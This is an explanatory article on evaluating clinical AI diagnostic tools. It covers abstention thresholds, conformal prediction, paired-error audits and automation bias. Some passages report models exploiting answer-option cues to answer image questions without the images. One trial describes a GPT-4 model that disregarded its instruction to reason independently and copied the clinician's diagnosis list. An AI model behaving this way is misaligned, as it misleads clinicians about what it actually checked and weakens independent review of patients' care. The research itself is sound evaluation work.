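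MoBayes can name only the diseases in its table. Kesmen and colleagues describe abstention as a safety valve for patients with other diseases, but the program may not abstain. Its probabilities compare the listed diseases only with one another, as a classifier's do, so a listed disease can still pass the threshold when the patient has an unlisted one.

### Right answers without the image

A model that answers questions about X-rays from their wording alone will be right when the patient has what such patients usually have. It will fail on unusual cases, and ordinary accuracy won't reveal this.

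In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from multiple-choice questions taken from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. GPT-5's accuracy on the whole set fell only from 81% to 68%. A good history can point to the diagnosis without a picture, so this isn't necessarily a fault. The researchers therefore selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer from the text alone. Guessing among the five options would score 20%. GPT-5 scored 66% with the image and 38% without it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 also scored about 38% without it. GPT-4o scored 3%, mostly because it refused to answer, which was the best response even though it would rank last on accuracy.

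GPT-5 seems to have used clues in the answer options. When Gu and colleagues replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20%. If it had memorised the right answers, it should still have picked them.

They also replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", the sensible choice when there is no image. Instead, the models' accuracy rose by 5 to 8 points. The models apparently ruled out "Unknown", and ruling out one of five options raises the accuracy of random guessing from 20% to 25%. However, the prompts told the models to reply only with one of the options, so the test shows how they behave under pressure to answer.

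#### The chest X-ray audit

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked nine systems 2,575 yes-or-no questions about findings on chest X-rays. They then covered the part of the image where radiologists had marked the finding, and separately covered an irrelevant part of the same size. If a system uses the image, its correct answers should sometimes change when the finding is covered, but hardly ever when the irrelevant part is.

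| System | Receives the image | Accuracy | Right answers that changed with the finding covered | Answers that changed with another area covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | Yes | 66% | 33% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Yes | 63% | 18% | 10% |
| MedGemma-27B-text | No | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| RAD-DINO | Yes | 59% | 6% | 0.5% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Yes | 55% | 34% | 6% |
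| LLaVA-Med-7B | Yes | 51% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | No | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | Yes | 43% | 40% | 44% |

A text-only model came within 5.7 points of the best system on the questions both answered, and it beat two models built to read medical images. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" almost every time, regardless of the image. Mistral's answers changed as readily for the irrelevant area as for the finding, though that comparison included only 25 cases.

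Two of the three systems that the paper counts as ignoring the image never received it. Of the seven that did receive it, five used it. The systems that used the image changed their answers about as often as radiologists did, so a rate of 33% is not necessarily low for a system that reads X-rays. A reader can sometimes infer a covered finding from the rest of the image. The text-only model's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from a radiologist's, which suggests that these questions are a poor measure of skill in reading X-rays.

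Another of the tests is harder to interpret. Lotfinia and colleagues swapped in a different patient's X-ray with the same finding, and the five image-using systems kept 75% to 82% of their right answers. A perfect reader would keep all of them because the finding is the same, so the result doesn't clearly show, as the researchers suggest, that most answers don't depend on the particular image.

The most worrying result for unusual patients is that, with the finding covered, Gemma-4 changed only 25% of its right answers on X-rays taken from front to back, compared with 73% on standard X-rays. Front-to-back X-rays are often bedside images of very ill patients. The other image-using systems showed the same pattern, although the difference was not significant in two of them.

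Giving models an option to decline helps some of them but not others. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) gave four models a "none of the above" option and tested them with a blank image, no image or an unrelated photograph. When asked to grade how suspicious the mammogram was, InternVL and Qwen chose that option 75% to 100% of the time. Lingshu chose it only for the unrelated photograph, and MedGemma almost never chose it. InternVL sometimes chose it while reporting confidence near zero, which may have meant no confidence in any grade. Evaluators should therefore record the choice and the confidence separately.

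A hospital can run most of these checks on its own tool in an afternoon. If the tool gives a diagnosis for a blank image, the hospital has found a fault without needing any confirmed cases.

### RadLE 2.0

Few tests give any credit for declining to answer, but the second version of Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, does. The original, from September 2025, had 50 difficult cases and compared models with radiologists mainly on accuracy. In *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) report scores of 83% for radiologists, 45% for trainees and 30% for GPT-5. By November, Gemini 3.0 Pro had reached 51% through its web interface and an average of 57% over three runs through its API. The lab keeps the cases private, so the model is unlikely to have learned the answers.

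The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the new version, which has 200 cases and which the lab gave to 16 models and a panel of radiologists. Each model rates its confidence from 0 to 4 and may reply "I don't know". A right answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong answer with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points, and the best model scored 758.

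Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, close to the radiologists', but Claude Fable 5 scored highest when points depended on confidence. Muse Spark 1.1 scored best on handover, a measure that combines how reliable a model's own answers are, how many cases it handles alone, and how well it passes uncertain cases to a radiologist. Open models and those trained for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence.

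A model can get fewer cases right than another and still score more points if it also gets far fewer wrong. The maximum is 10 points a case, a wrong answer given with full confidence loses 10, and "I don't know" scores zero. Suppose one model answers all 200 cases with full confidence and gets 120 right. It scores (120 − 80) × 10 = 400. Another answers only 120 cases with full confidence, gets 96 right and replies "I don't know" to the other 80. It scores (96 − 24) × 10 = 720.

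The scoring rule subtracts as many points for a confident mistake as it adds for a confident correct answer. A hospital that would penalize wrong diagnoses much more heavily might rank the 16 models differently. The cases are also deliberately hard, so the scores don't predict performance on routine scans. The lab has announced a full paper with an analysis of the errors. The Decoder's account doesn't include margins of error or the number of points given for an answer with middling confidence.

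### Emergencies in triage

Triage advice raises a similar problem, because the most urgent cases are few and mistakes in them matter most. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a structured test of ChatGPT Health, a chatbot for the public, that Ramaswamy and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They gave it written cases ranging from sore throats to acute abdominal pain. In more than half of the emergencies, it recommended seeking care within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. It also did not consistently offer crisis resources for a patient who was thinking of suicide. Its advice was more accurate when the case included vital signs or laboratory results, which someone at home often doesn't have.

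Suppose 20 of every 1,000 users have an emergency, and a chatbot gives 11 of them advice that isn't urgent enough but advises everyone else correctly. It is 98.9% accurate, yet it gives the wrong advice in more than half of the emergencies. An evaluator should therefore report the results for each level of urgency, and count advice that is too cautious separately from advice that isn't cautious enough. A chatbot that sent everyone to the emergency department would never miss an emergency, but it would also send people who only had a sore throat.

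Ranji asks whether the model had learned enough about uncommon but dangerous conditions. A gap in its knowledge could explain the results, but so could too high a threshold for alarming people about dangers it recognised. Asking the model for the likely diagnosis as well as the advice would help distinguish these explanations.

### A threshold from the costs

How confident a tool should be before it answers depends on the harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one costs 9, and abstaining counts as 0. If the chance of being right is p, the average result of answering is

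p × 1 − (1 − p) × 9

This is above zero only if p is above 90%. More generally,

threshold = cost of a wrong answer ÷ (cost of a wrong answer + gain from a right one)

Passing a case to a doctor takes the doctor's time and may delay treatment. If the scoring deducts half a point for this, answering is better whenever its average score is above −0.5, which lowers the confidence threshold to 85%. The harm from a wrong answer also differs between diagnoses, so a tool might need 99% confidence to rule out a heart attack but only 70% to suggest a cold sore.

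The rule requires accurate probabilities. If a tool states 92% on cases where it is right 80% of the time, it loses an average of 1 point per answer on those cases. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), which tests language models' stated confidence on brain MRI scans, traces the trade-off between errors and abstentions to Chow's "reject option". It cites earlier audits in which models answered nearly every question and had an average confidence of 82% to 97% on their wrong answers. A 90% threshold would let many of those mistakes through, so the evaluator has to check calibration, and repair it if possible, before setting a threshold.

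### Risk–coverage curves

A risk–coverage curve plots the share of the tool's answers that are wrong (risk) against the share of cases it answers (coverage) at each possible confidence threshold. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, withholding the least confident answers would leave the risk unchanged. The better confidence predicts correctness, the faster the risk falls as coverage shrinks.

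Kesmen and colleagues report the figures needed to draw such a curve. They ran MoBayes on the same 50 synthetic patients with different language models handling the conversation, then applied a range of thresholds. The table shows two of those models and the points each would earn if a wrong answer lost nine times as many points as a right answer gained.

| Threshold | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite: answered | Wrong | Points | GPT-5.4-nano: answered | Wrong | Points |
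|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 13 | −80 | 50 | 11 | −60 |
| 50% | 43 | 9 | −47 | 45 | 8 | −35 |
| 70% | 33 | 4 | −7 | 40 | 8 | −40 |
| 90% | 30 | 2 | +10 | 34 | 5 | −16 |
| 95% | 29 | 1 | +19 | 32 | 4 | −8 |

MoBayes does slightly better with GPT-5.4-nano when it has to answer for every patient, but better with Flash Lite when it may abstain. Abstaining lowers the Flash Lite version's risk from 26% to 3%. With errors weighted this heavily, the GPT-5.4-nano version is worse than using no tool at every threshold shown. These differences come from a few patients, so another 50 patients might reverse them.

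Kesmen and colleagues' combined score would lead to a different choice. It gives equal weight to coverage and to accuracy on answered cases, and for Flash Lite it is highest at a threshold of 20%. At that threshold, the system answers for 48 of the 50 patients and gets 11 wrong. Kesmen and colleagues also chose each threshold and measured its results on the same patients, which makes the results look better than they should.

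Risk and coverage are each hard to interpret without the other. When the simulated patient was distrustful and gave short answers, the language model alone was right in 89% of the cases it answered, and MoBayes in 88%. But the language model answered only 36% of the cases, while MoBayes answered 96%.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A model's confidence can stay high on a patient unlike any in its training data, so some tools have a separate detector that checks the input before anyone sees the model's answer. The simplest detector is a set of rules that reject, for example, patients under 18, images of the wrong body part and impossible laboratory values. Rules are easy to build and test, but they catch only the problems someone anticipated.

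Other detectors measure how far a new case lies from the training cases. Suppose two blood tests normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. A patient's results are 1.5 standard deviations above average on one and 1.5 below on the other. Neither is remarkable alone. The Mahalanobis distance, which takes the correlation into account, has a square of

(1.5² + 1.5² + 2 × 0.8 × 1.5 × 1.5) ÷ (1 − 0.8²) = 22.5

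If the results follow a bell-shaped distribution, only about 1 patient in 77,000 is this far from the average. A patient with both results 1.5 standard deviations above average has a squared distance of 2.5, which 29% of patients exceed. For images, the detector usually compares a network's internal values rather than the pixels. Another approach is to train several models on the same data and flag the cases on which they disagree.

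All these detectors can miss a rare disease that looks like a common one. The image resembles thousands in the training data, so its distance from them is small, and several models trained on that data may all make the same mistake. The detectors can also flag harmless differences, such as a pacemaker or slightly brighter images from a new scanner.

Unfamiliar cases are rare, so most of a detector's flags will be false alarms. If 1% of cases are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest, only 14% of its flags are correct. Developers often test a detector on obvious mismatches, such as knee images among chest images, where catching 80% would be easy. The hospital's test should use difficult cases, including rare diseases that resemble common ones, and report how many of each kind the detector catches.

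### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single diagnosis with a short list that includes the correct one at a rate chosen in advance. It works with any model that scores the possible diagnoses, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

Suppose a hospital wants the list to include the right diagnosis for 90% of patients, and has 99 past cases with confirmed diagnoses that the model never trained on. The procedure has four steps:

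1. For each past case, subtract the probability the tool gave to the right diagnosis from 1. If the patient had pneumonia and the tool gave it 70%, the score is 0.30. A high score means the tool did badly.
2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Multiply the number of cases plus one by the desired coverage, and round up if necessary. Here 100 × 0.90 = 90, so the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. Say it is 0.85.
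4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score would be 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

If the tool gives a new patient 60% for pneumonia, 25% for heart failure, 10% for a blood clot and 5% for a tumour, the list is pneumonia and heart failure.

The guarantee holds because, if the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 old ones, her score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are sorted. So it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case her right diagnosis is on the list. The 90% is an average over possible sets of 99 cases. For any one set, the true coverage will usually be between about 83% and 95%, and more cases narrow this range.

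A hospital can let the tool answer when its list has one diagnosis and pass the case to a doctor otherwise. But the 90% applies to all the lists together, so single diagnoses may be right less often. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients get a list with one diagnosis and 400 get a longer one, and the right diagnosis is missing for 100 patients. If all 100 are among the 600, the tool's single diagnoses are right only 83% of the time. The evaluator therefore has to measure the accuracy of single diagnoses separately.

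#### Where the guarantee fails

Coverage, the share of patients whose list of possible diagnoses includes the correct one, holds on average over all patients, so it can be poor for a rare disease. Suppose a hospital asks for 90% coverage, and 2% of its patients have a disease that their lists include only half the time. If coverage for everyone else is 90.8%, total coverage is 0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 90.8% ≈ 90%, so the tool still meets the hospital's target.

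One remedy is to calculate a separate cutoff for each disease from past patients who had it. For 90% coverage, this takes at least nine patients. With nine, the cutoff is the largest of their scores, because (9 + 1) × 0.90 = 9. With eight or fewer, the only safe choice is to put the disease on every list. Even with nine, there is a one in ten chance that the cutoff will give a true coverage below about 77%. A hospital would need around 450 patients to find nine with a disease that affects 2% of them, and around 9,000 if it affects 0.1%.

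The guarantee also fails under distribution shift, because new patients come from a different population than the old ones. Suppose the lists include the right diagnosis for 95% of typical patients and 60% of atypical ones, and a seventh of patients are atypical. Overall coverage is then 90%. If the hospital becomes a referral centre and half its patients are atypical, coverage falls to 77.5%, but the lists look the same. For a disease the tool has no label for, coverage is zero whatever the cutoff. The hospital can recalculate the cutoff from recent cases, but only after doctors have confirmed those patients' diagnoses.

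### The cases that come back to staff

When a tool answers the easy cases and abstains on the others, doctors are left with the cases that take longer. Suppose a department has 200 scans a day, of which 120 are easy and take 3 minutes each, and 80 are hard and take 10 minutes each, for a total of 1,160 minutes. If the tool handles all the easy ones, it reads 60% of the scans but does only 31% of the work. A manager who cut the staff by 60% would leave the remaining doctors with far more work than they could do.

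The doctors will also appear to get worse. If they are right about 98% of easy scans and 80% of hard ones, their overall accuracy falls from 91% to 80% when the tool leaves them only the hard scans, although nobody's skill has changed. An evaluator has to compare doctors before and after the tool's arrival on cases of the same difficulty.

The tool would have answered some of the returned cases correctly. At a threshold of 70%, the Flash Lite version of MoBayes withheld 17 answers, 8 of which were correct. A hospital can record the withheld answers, hide them from the doctor, and later compare them with the doctor's own. If the withheld answers are nearly as good as those the tool gave, the threshold takes up doctors' time without preventing many mistakes.

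## Testing the clinician and the tool together

A clinician usually makes the final decision even when the tool gives an answer, so patients' care depends on how the two perform together. Their separate error rates can't predict this, because a tool, like a second radiologist, can correct only the errors it doesn't also make. An evaluator therefore has to compare results case by case, first with the clinician and the tool each working alone and then with the clinician using the tool.

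### The paired-error audit

Amoei and colleagues propose a procedure for the first comparison, which they call a paired-error audit:

1. Collect cases from the hospital for which reviewers can establish the correct diagnosis, and decide in advance what will count as right.
2. Have a clinician record a diagnosis and a plan before seeing any output from the tool.
3. Run the tool on exactly the same information, with its version and settings locked.
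4. Mark both answers against the reference diagnosis.
5. Sort the cases into four cells according to who was right.

Their invented example has 1,000 cases.

| | Tool right | Tool wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The tool could help the clinician avoid errors on the 80 patients (8.0%) whom only the clinician got wrong. It could also mislead the clinician about the 60 (6.0%) whom only the tool got wrong. Neither can correct the other on the 15 (1.5%) whom both got wrong.

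The clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the tool in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong in 9.5% × 7.5% = 0.71% of cases. The audit found 2.1 times that rate, so the tool does worse than usual on the patients the clinician gets wrong. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital set a limit on these shared errors beforehand, for example 1.2 times the rate expected from independence, and a stricter limit for cases where an error could do serious harm.

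A limit of 1.2 is strict. The tool in the example fails to meet it, although the tool is correct in 80 of the 95 cases the clinician gets wrong (84%). If their errors were independent, it would be correct in 88 of those cases, so the overlap means 8 fewer chances to correct the clinician per 1,000 patients. Two good clinicians, whose errors also overlap, would probably fail to meet the limit too. Errors overlap even in separately written software. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which 27 versions of a program each went through a million tests and failed together substantially more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

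It may be fairer to compare the tool with a second clinician who reads the same cases than to expect its errors to be independent of the first clinician's. If the second clinician repeats 30 of the first clinician's errors and the tool repeats 15, the tool is the better check on the first clinician.

When the clinician and the tool are both wrong, it also helps to record whether they gave the same wrong diagnosis. Staff can see that something is wrong when the two diagnoses differ, but have no reason to look again when they match.

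### Why 1,000 cases may be too few

In the example, the 95% interval for the rate of shared errors runs from 0.9% to 2.5%. This is entirely above the limit of 0.86% (1.2 × 0.71%), so the tool fails. Passing is much harder because the whole interval must be below the limit. With 1,000 cases, that requires two or fewer shared errors, but a clinician and tool with independent errors would average seven. Amoei and colleagues calculate that such a pair would pass 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

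An audit of 1,000 cases can therefore show that two readers' errors overlap badly, but it can rarely show that they don't. Few hospitals could establish the right diagnosis for 20,000 patients, so most will need a looser limit. If the limit were twice the rate expected from independent errors, the same pair would pass about 43% of audits with 1,000 cases and about 95% of audits with 3,000.

Dangerous errors need separate attention. If 1% of cases involve a risk of serious harm, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 10. That may be enough to reveal a problem but not to measure how common it is.

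### How far the errors overlap

Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published the four cells for unaided clinicians and a locked language model on its own cases. The best available evidence comes from written test cases.

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five language models from 2024 or earlier on 2,133 cases from an online platform. When a model left the right diagnosis off its list of five diagnoses, an individual physician named it in 30% to 38% of those cases, depending on the model. When a physician missed it, the models named it in 31% to 51% of those cases.

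The physicians' and models' errors were still not independent. Physicians missed the diagnosis in 49% of cases and the most accurate model missed it in 34%. If their errors were independent, both would have missed it in 17% of cases, but the published figures imply that both missed it in about 24%, or 1.4 times as many. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the physicians, because they could enter a single diagnosis while the models had to give five.

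In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026) had eight physicians and five AI systems question simulated patients in 150 invented Polish primary-care cases. The systems were Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Doctorina, a product for patients built on several OpenAI models. All five systems named the wrong main diagnosis in eight cases, and in seven of those, every physician who had seen the case was wrong too.

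If the systems' errors were independent, all five would be wrong together in about one case in 1,000, so the expected number among 150 cases is 0.15. Errors also overlapped between pairs of systems. Doctorina and Kimi K3 were both wrong in 15 cases, compared with about 6 expected if their errors were independent. A hospital that buys a second AI system to check the first should expect it to be wrong about many of the same patients.

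The seven cases are less conclusive about physicians, because only one or two physicians saw each case. Sensible readers will also all appear to fail if the "correct" diagnosis is doubtful or the simulated patient never revealed a decisive fact. Nkansah and colleagues list both as possible explanations, along with unusual presentations and shared faults in reasoning. In an audit, reviewers should re-examine every shared error before counting it.

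Six of the study's nine authors have ties to Doctorina. One co-founded it and is its chief medical officer, another is its clinical lead, a third is an affiliated medical expert, and three helped to develop the technology. The reviewers could also see which source had produced each answer. These facts matter most for the study's main claim, that Doctorina was right in 82% of cases and physicians in 57%. They matter less for the shared failures, which don't make the product look good.

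A similar overlap occurs in image reading. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2024 mammography screening study by Jiang and colleagues, in which the lesions that radiologists found difficult were also difficult for AI.

### What clinicians do with wrong advice

An audit that collects the clinician's and the tool's answers separately measures only how much the tool could add. When clinicians use the tool, they may accept its mistakes, which is called automation bias, or ignore its good advice.

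*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial of automation bias, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises the result. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70% did. One group received suggestions without errors. For the other group, the researchers inserted serious mistakes into some of the suggestions. According to Amoei and colleagues, the wrong recommendations lowered the second group's accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points.

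The comparison group received error-free AI advice, so that gap reflects both the harm from wrong advice and the missed benefit of correct advice. A third group without AI would have separated the two effects. The trial does show that 20 hours of training doesn't reliably protect physicians against wrong advice.

Other clinicians trust a tool too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a randomised study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard. The AI model ranked chest X-rays better than 78% of the radiologists did, but seeing its output did not improve their performance on average because they underweighted it. The output helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the model was confident, and it did harm when the model was unsure. Rajpurkar proposes that AI read the cases on which it is confident and show its advice on the others only when the clinician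 is unsure. This works only if the model's confidence is accurate, so the hospital has to test that first.

### What makes advice persuasive

AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports a study in which Song and colleagues gave 10 readers 100 chest imaging cases, along with a language model's diagnosis and its reasons. Higher model confidence and greater reader expertise were both associated with better use of the advice. The odds of a good outcome were 3.82 times as high with higher confidence and 2.06 times as high with greater expertise.

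Well-argued reasons made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion, but they also multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong one by 1.71. A reader who would otherwise accept 40% of wrong suggestions would then accept 53%. In one case, the model mistook a usually benign tumour of the lung's lining for a cancer and gave a persuasive description of the scan, and four of five readers agreed with it. Greater expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.54), which would lower the 40% to about 26%.

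According to the report on the study, descriptions written by radiologists also raised the model's accuracy from 27% to 76%. But GPT-5 received the descriptions, while GPT-4o received only images, so much of the gain may be due to GPT-5 being the better model.

A test that uses only obvious errors will make staff look safer than they are. Testers should also include wrong suggestions with convincing explanations, preferably ones the tool has produced, and report the results separately for junior and senior staff.

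### Measuring reliance

Two rates describe how clinicians use a tool. Both require the clinician to commit to an answer, see the tool's answer and then decide again:

good advice taken = wrong answers the clinician changed to the tool's right one ÷ cases where the clinician began wrong and the tool was right

bad advice resisted = right answers the clinician kept ÷ cases where the clinician began right and the tool was wrong

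In the audit above, 80 cases belong to the first group and 60 to the second. Suppose clinicians follow half of the good advice and 30% of the bad. They correct 40 errors and make 18 new ones, so their errors fall from 95 to 73. If they follow only a fifth of the good advice, they correct 16 errors and still make 18 new ones, which leaves them with 97, two more than without the tool.

Only 6% of these cases involve wrong advice to a clinician who was right, so a test with 100 ordinary patients would contain about six. The evaluator can add more such cases and then weight the results to match the usual mix. But clinicians who receive wrong advice half the time will soon stop trusting the tool and no longer behave as they would at work, which limits how many cases the evaluator can add.

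### A tool can teach its users the wrong base rate

A tool trained on far too many cases of a rare disease may suggest that disease too often, which can compound the user's own neglect of base rates. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) tested this combination on 46 members of the British public. Participants read lists of symptoms and chose between a common cold, influenza and dengue, a tropical infection that the instructions described as very rare in Europe. They then saw a tool's advice and could change their answer. Each participant did 60 cases with a tool trained on equal numbers of the three diseases and 60 with one trained mostly on dengue.

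Advice from the balanced tool reduced the odds of choosing dengue over a cold by about a fifth. Advice from the unbalanced tool raised them by more than half, so its effect on the odds was twice that of the balanced tool. As the cases went on, participants using the unbalanced tool chose dengue more often even before they saw the advice, while those using the balanced tool chose it less often.

Participants also seem to have noticed that something was wrong with the unbalanced tool. They accepted its correct advice only 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the balanced tool, and resisted its wrong advice 75% of the time, compared with 58%. They could distrust the tool in individual cases and still adopt the overall impression it gave of which diseases are common.

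The participants were lay people, and half of the advice in both conditions was wrong, so the effect may not be the same size in doctors. The drift was also partly rational, since someone who keeps seeing "dengue" from a tool has some reason to think dengue is going round. A hospital can check for the same drift by asking staff how common the disease is on their ward, before the tool arrives and again some months later, and comparing their answers with the records.

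### When the model copies the clinician

Clinicians can also influence the model. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 US clinicians diagnosed up to six difficult cases with a customised GPT-4. Some used the model from the start, while others first worked with ordinary resources, then pasted the case and their own answers into the model for a second opinion.

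The model's instructions were to finish its own analysis before considering the clinician's. The transcripts suggested that it wasn't doing so, so the researchers checked, using the 58-case analysis mentioned earlier. The model repeated the clinician's whole list 48% of the time when it answered second. When it answered first, without having seen the clinician's list, the two lists matched 3% of the time, which gives a rough baseline for how often they would match anyway. The analysis was exploratory and the sample small, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

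The software has to withhold the clinician's opinion from the model until it has stored the model's answer, because telling the model to be independent is not enough. It also has to withhold any referral letter or nurse's note that already names a diagnosis.

### Whether teams do better

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% after a second opinion from the model and 85% when they used it from the start. Both groups did significantly better with the model. The 75% comes from the second-opinion group's first answers, so part of that group's gain may come from looking at the case twice.

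AI tools can greatly improve clinicians' diagnoses of rare diseases. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested PULSE, a language model that searches the medical literature, on 82 real cases of uncommon hormonal disease. Five junior specialists diagnosed the cases alone and again after reading PULSE's answer. They corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong diagnoses. They also abandoned some correct ones, but all five became more accurate overall. For the rarest diseases, their accuracy rose to between 47% and 50%, regardless of where it started.

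The developers ran this test themselves. Such gains also depend on how often clinicians are wrong without the tool. Suppose its advice corrects 40% of a doctor's wrong answers and makes 10% of her right ones wrong. If she gets 35 of 100 rare cases right on her own, the advice corrects 26 answers and spoils 3 or 4. If she gets 90 of 100 common cases right, it corrects 4 and spoils 9. A tool would probably mislead her less often on common cases, but a benefit found in rare disease may not extend to a hospital's ordinary patients.

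The clinician and tool together also have to do better than the tool alone. A 2026 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, cited by Amoei and colleagues, found that teams of clinicians and language models did not reliably do better than whichever of the two was better alone. Everett and colleagues' trial fits this finding. The model alone scored 87% according to the paper's results section (90% according to its abstract), and neither team's score differed significantly from the model's. PULSE alone was right in 57% of cases, and the five specialists who consulted it afterwards were right in 48% to 56%. Each specialist also finished with a wrong answer in at least 32 of the 35 cases that PULSE got wrong.

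An evaluator should therefore report three results on the same cases: the clinician alone, the tool alone and the two together. Comparing only clinicians with and without the tool would have made PULSE look like a success and hidden that the specialists corrected almost none of its errors.

### Who answers first

The table compares three ways of organising the work.

| Workflow | Main advantage | Main risk | Results |
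|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician first, then the tool | Leaves a record of the clinician's unaided judgement | The clinician drops a right answer, or the model copies a wrong one | Everett and colleagues: 82%; Huang and colleagues: 48–56% |
| Tool from the start | May suggest a diagnosis the clinician wouldn't have considered | The tool's answer becomes the first impression, and nobody knows what the clinician would have thought | Everett and colleagues: 85%; Huang and colleagues: 45–62% |
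| Both separately, then a comparison | Neither can influence the other | Takes more time, and somebody has to settle the disagreements | Zöller and colleagues: combined lists beat physicians alone and models alone |

The difference between 82% and 85% could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, clinicians who used the model from the start scored 8.9 points higher, a significant difference.

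Huang and colleagues found that physicians who had PULSE's answer from the start agreed with it less closely than those who first made up their own minds. The physicians who had the answer from the start were right in 3 to 14 of the 35 cases that PULSE got wrong, but they also missed more of the cases it got right. The order may not be the cause, because the groups were made up of different people, and one had three residents among its six physicians while the other had none among its five. Still, deciding on an answer first doesn't guarantee that a clinician will stick to it.

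Zöller and colleagues got their result with a program that merged the lists and gave more weight to accurate sources. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. No physician saw a model's answer, so the study shows how well separate judgements can work if staff let a formula combine them.

The main advantage of asking the clinician first is that it helps with monitoring. The present evidence doesn't show that it gives the most accurate diagnoses. Amoei and colleagues want clinicians to record their own judgement in every case before seeing the model's, which allows the hospital to repeat the audit with patients from daily practice. If that takes too long, a random sample of cases would be enough.

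The hospital should repeat the joint test after every major update. Suppose a new version of the tool in the example is wrong in 6% of cases instead of 7.5%, but the number of cases that both the tool and the clinician get wrong rises from 15 to 30. Although the new version is more accurate, it could help correct only 65 of the clinician's 95 errors, down from 80.

### Who settles a disagreement

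In the worked example, the clinician and the tool disagree in 140 of 1,000 cases where one of them is right, and both are wrong in another 15. Always following the clinician leaves 95 errors in total, and always following the tool leaves 75. Amoei and colleagues recommend sending the disagreements to an independent second clinician. If she settles 80% of them correctly, 28 errors remain, or 43 with the 15 shared ones. She has to be right in at least 57% of them to do as well as the tool alone. This is harder than it sounds, because either the first clinician or the tool, both competent readers, has already got each of these cases wrong.

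The reviewer should see the case before she sees either diagnosis, and then see both without being told which came from the tool. Otherwise she may side with a colleague or with the software out of habit. This review takes up her time for 14% of patients. A hospital that can't spare that much of her time could have her review only the disagreements in which one of the two diagnoses is dangerous.

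When the clinician and the tool agree, no second clinician looks at the case. In the example, they agree in up to 860 cases and are both wrong in 15 of them. The hospital can find these errors only by reviewing a random sample of the cases where they agree or by following what happens to the patients.

### Whether clinicians lose their skills

A clinician can catch a tool's mistakes only if she can still do the work without it. The best-known evidence of skill loss is an observational study of colonoscopy at four Polish centres (Budzyń et al., 2025). Before the centres introduced an AI system that highlights polyps, experienced doctors found at least one precancerous growth in about 28% of examinations. Afterwards, the rate was about 22% in examinations done without the system. The fall is a reason for concern, but it doesn't prove that AI caused it, because the study wasn't randomized and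 the patients or the workload may have differed between the two periods.

Experiments with beginners suggest the opposite. In *Tool and tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) taught 336 medical trainees to recognise lung cancer on CT scans and randomly assigned them to have AI help during training, the test, both or neither. Those who trained with AI and took the test without it were right 71.0% of the time, compared with 67.8% for those who never had it. In a second experiment with 240 other trainees, those who used AI for the first 15 scans did better on the next 15 without it than those who had worked alone throughout.

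Trainees who had AI only during the test were right more often (75.5%) than those who never had it, but they found fewer of the cancers (about 71%, compared with 79%). Average accuracy did not show this harm because it rose entirely through fewer false alarms.

The two sets of results are compatible. A beginner can learn from a tool that marks the suspicious spot and describes it, while an expert who has stopped searching for polyps may get out of practice over months. The experiments were also too short to show the effects of years of use. A hospital can monitor clinicians' skills by testing each one on similar sets of cases without the tool, once before introducing it and every year afterwards, and reporting sensitivity and specificity separately.
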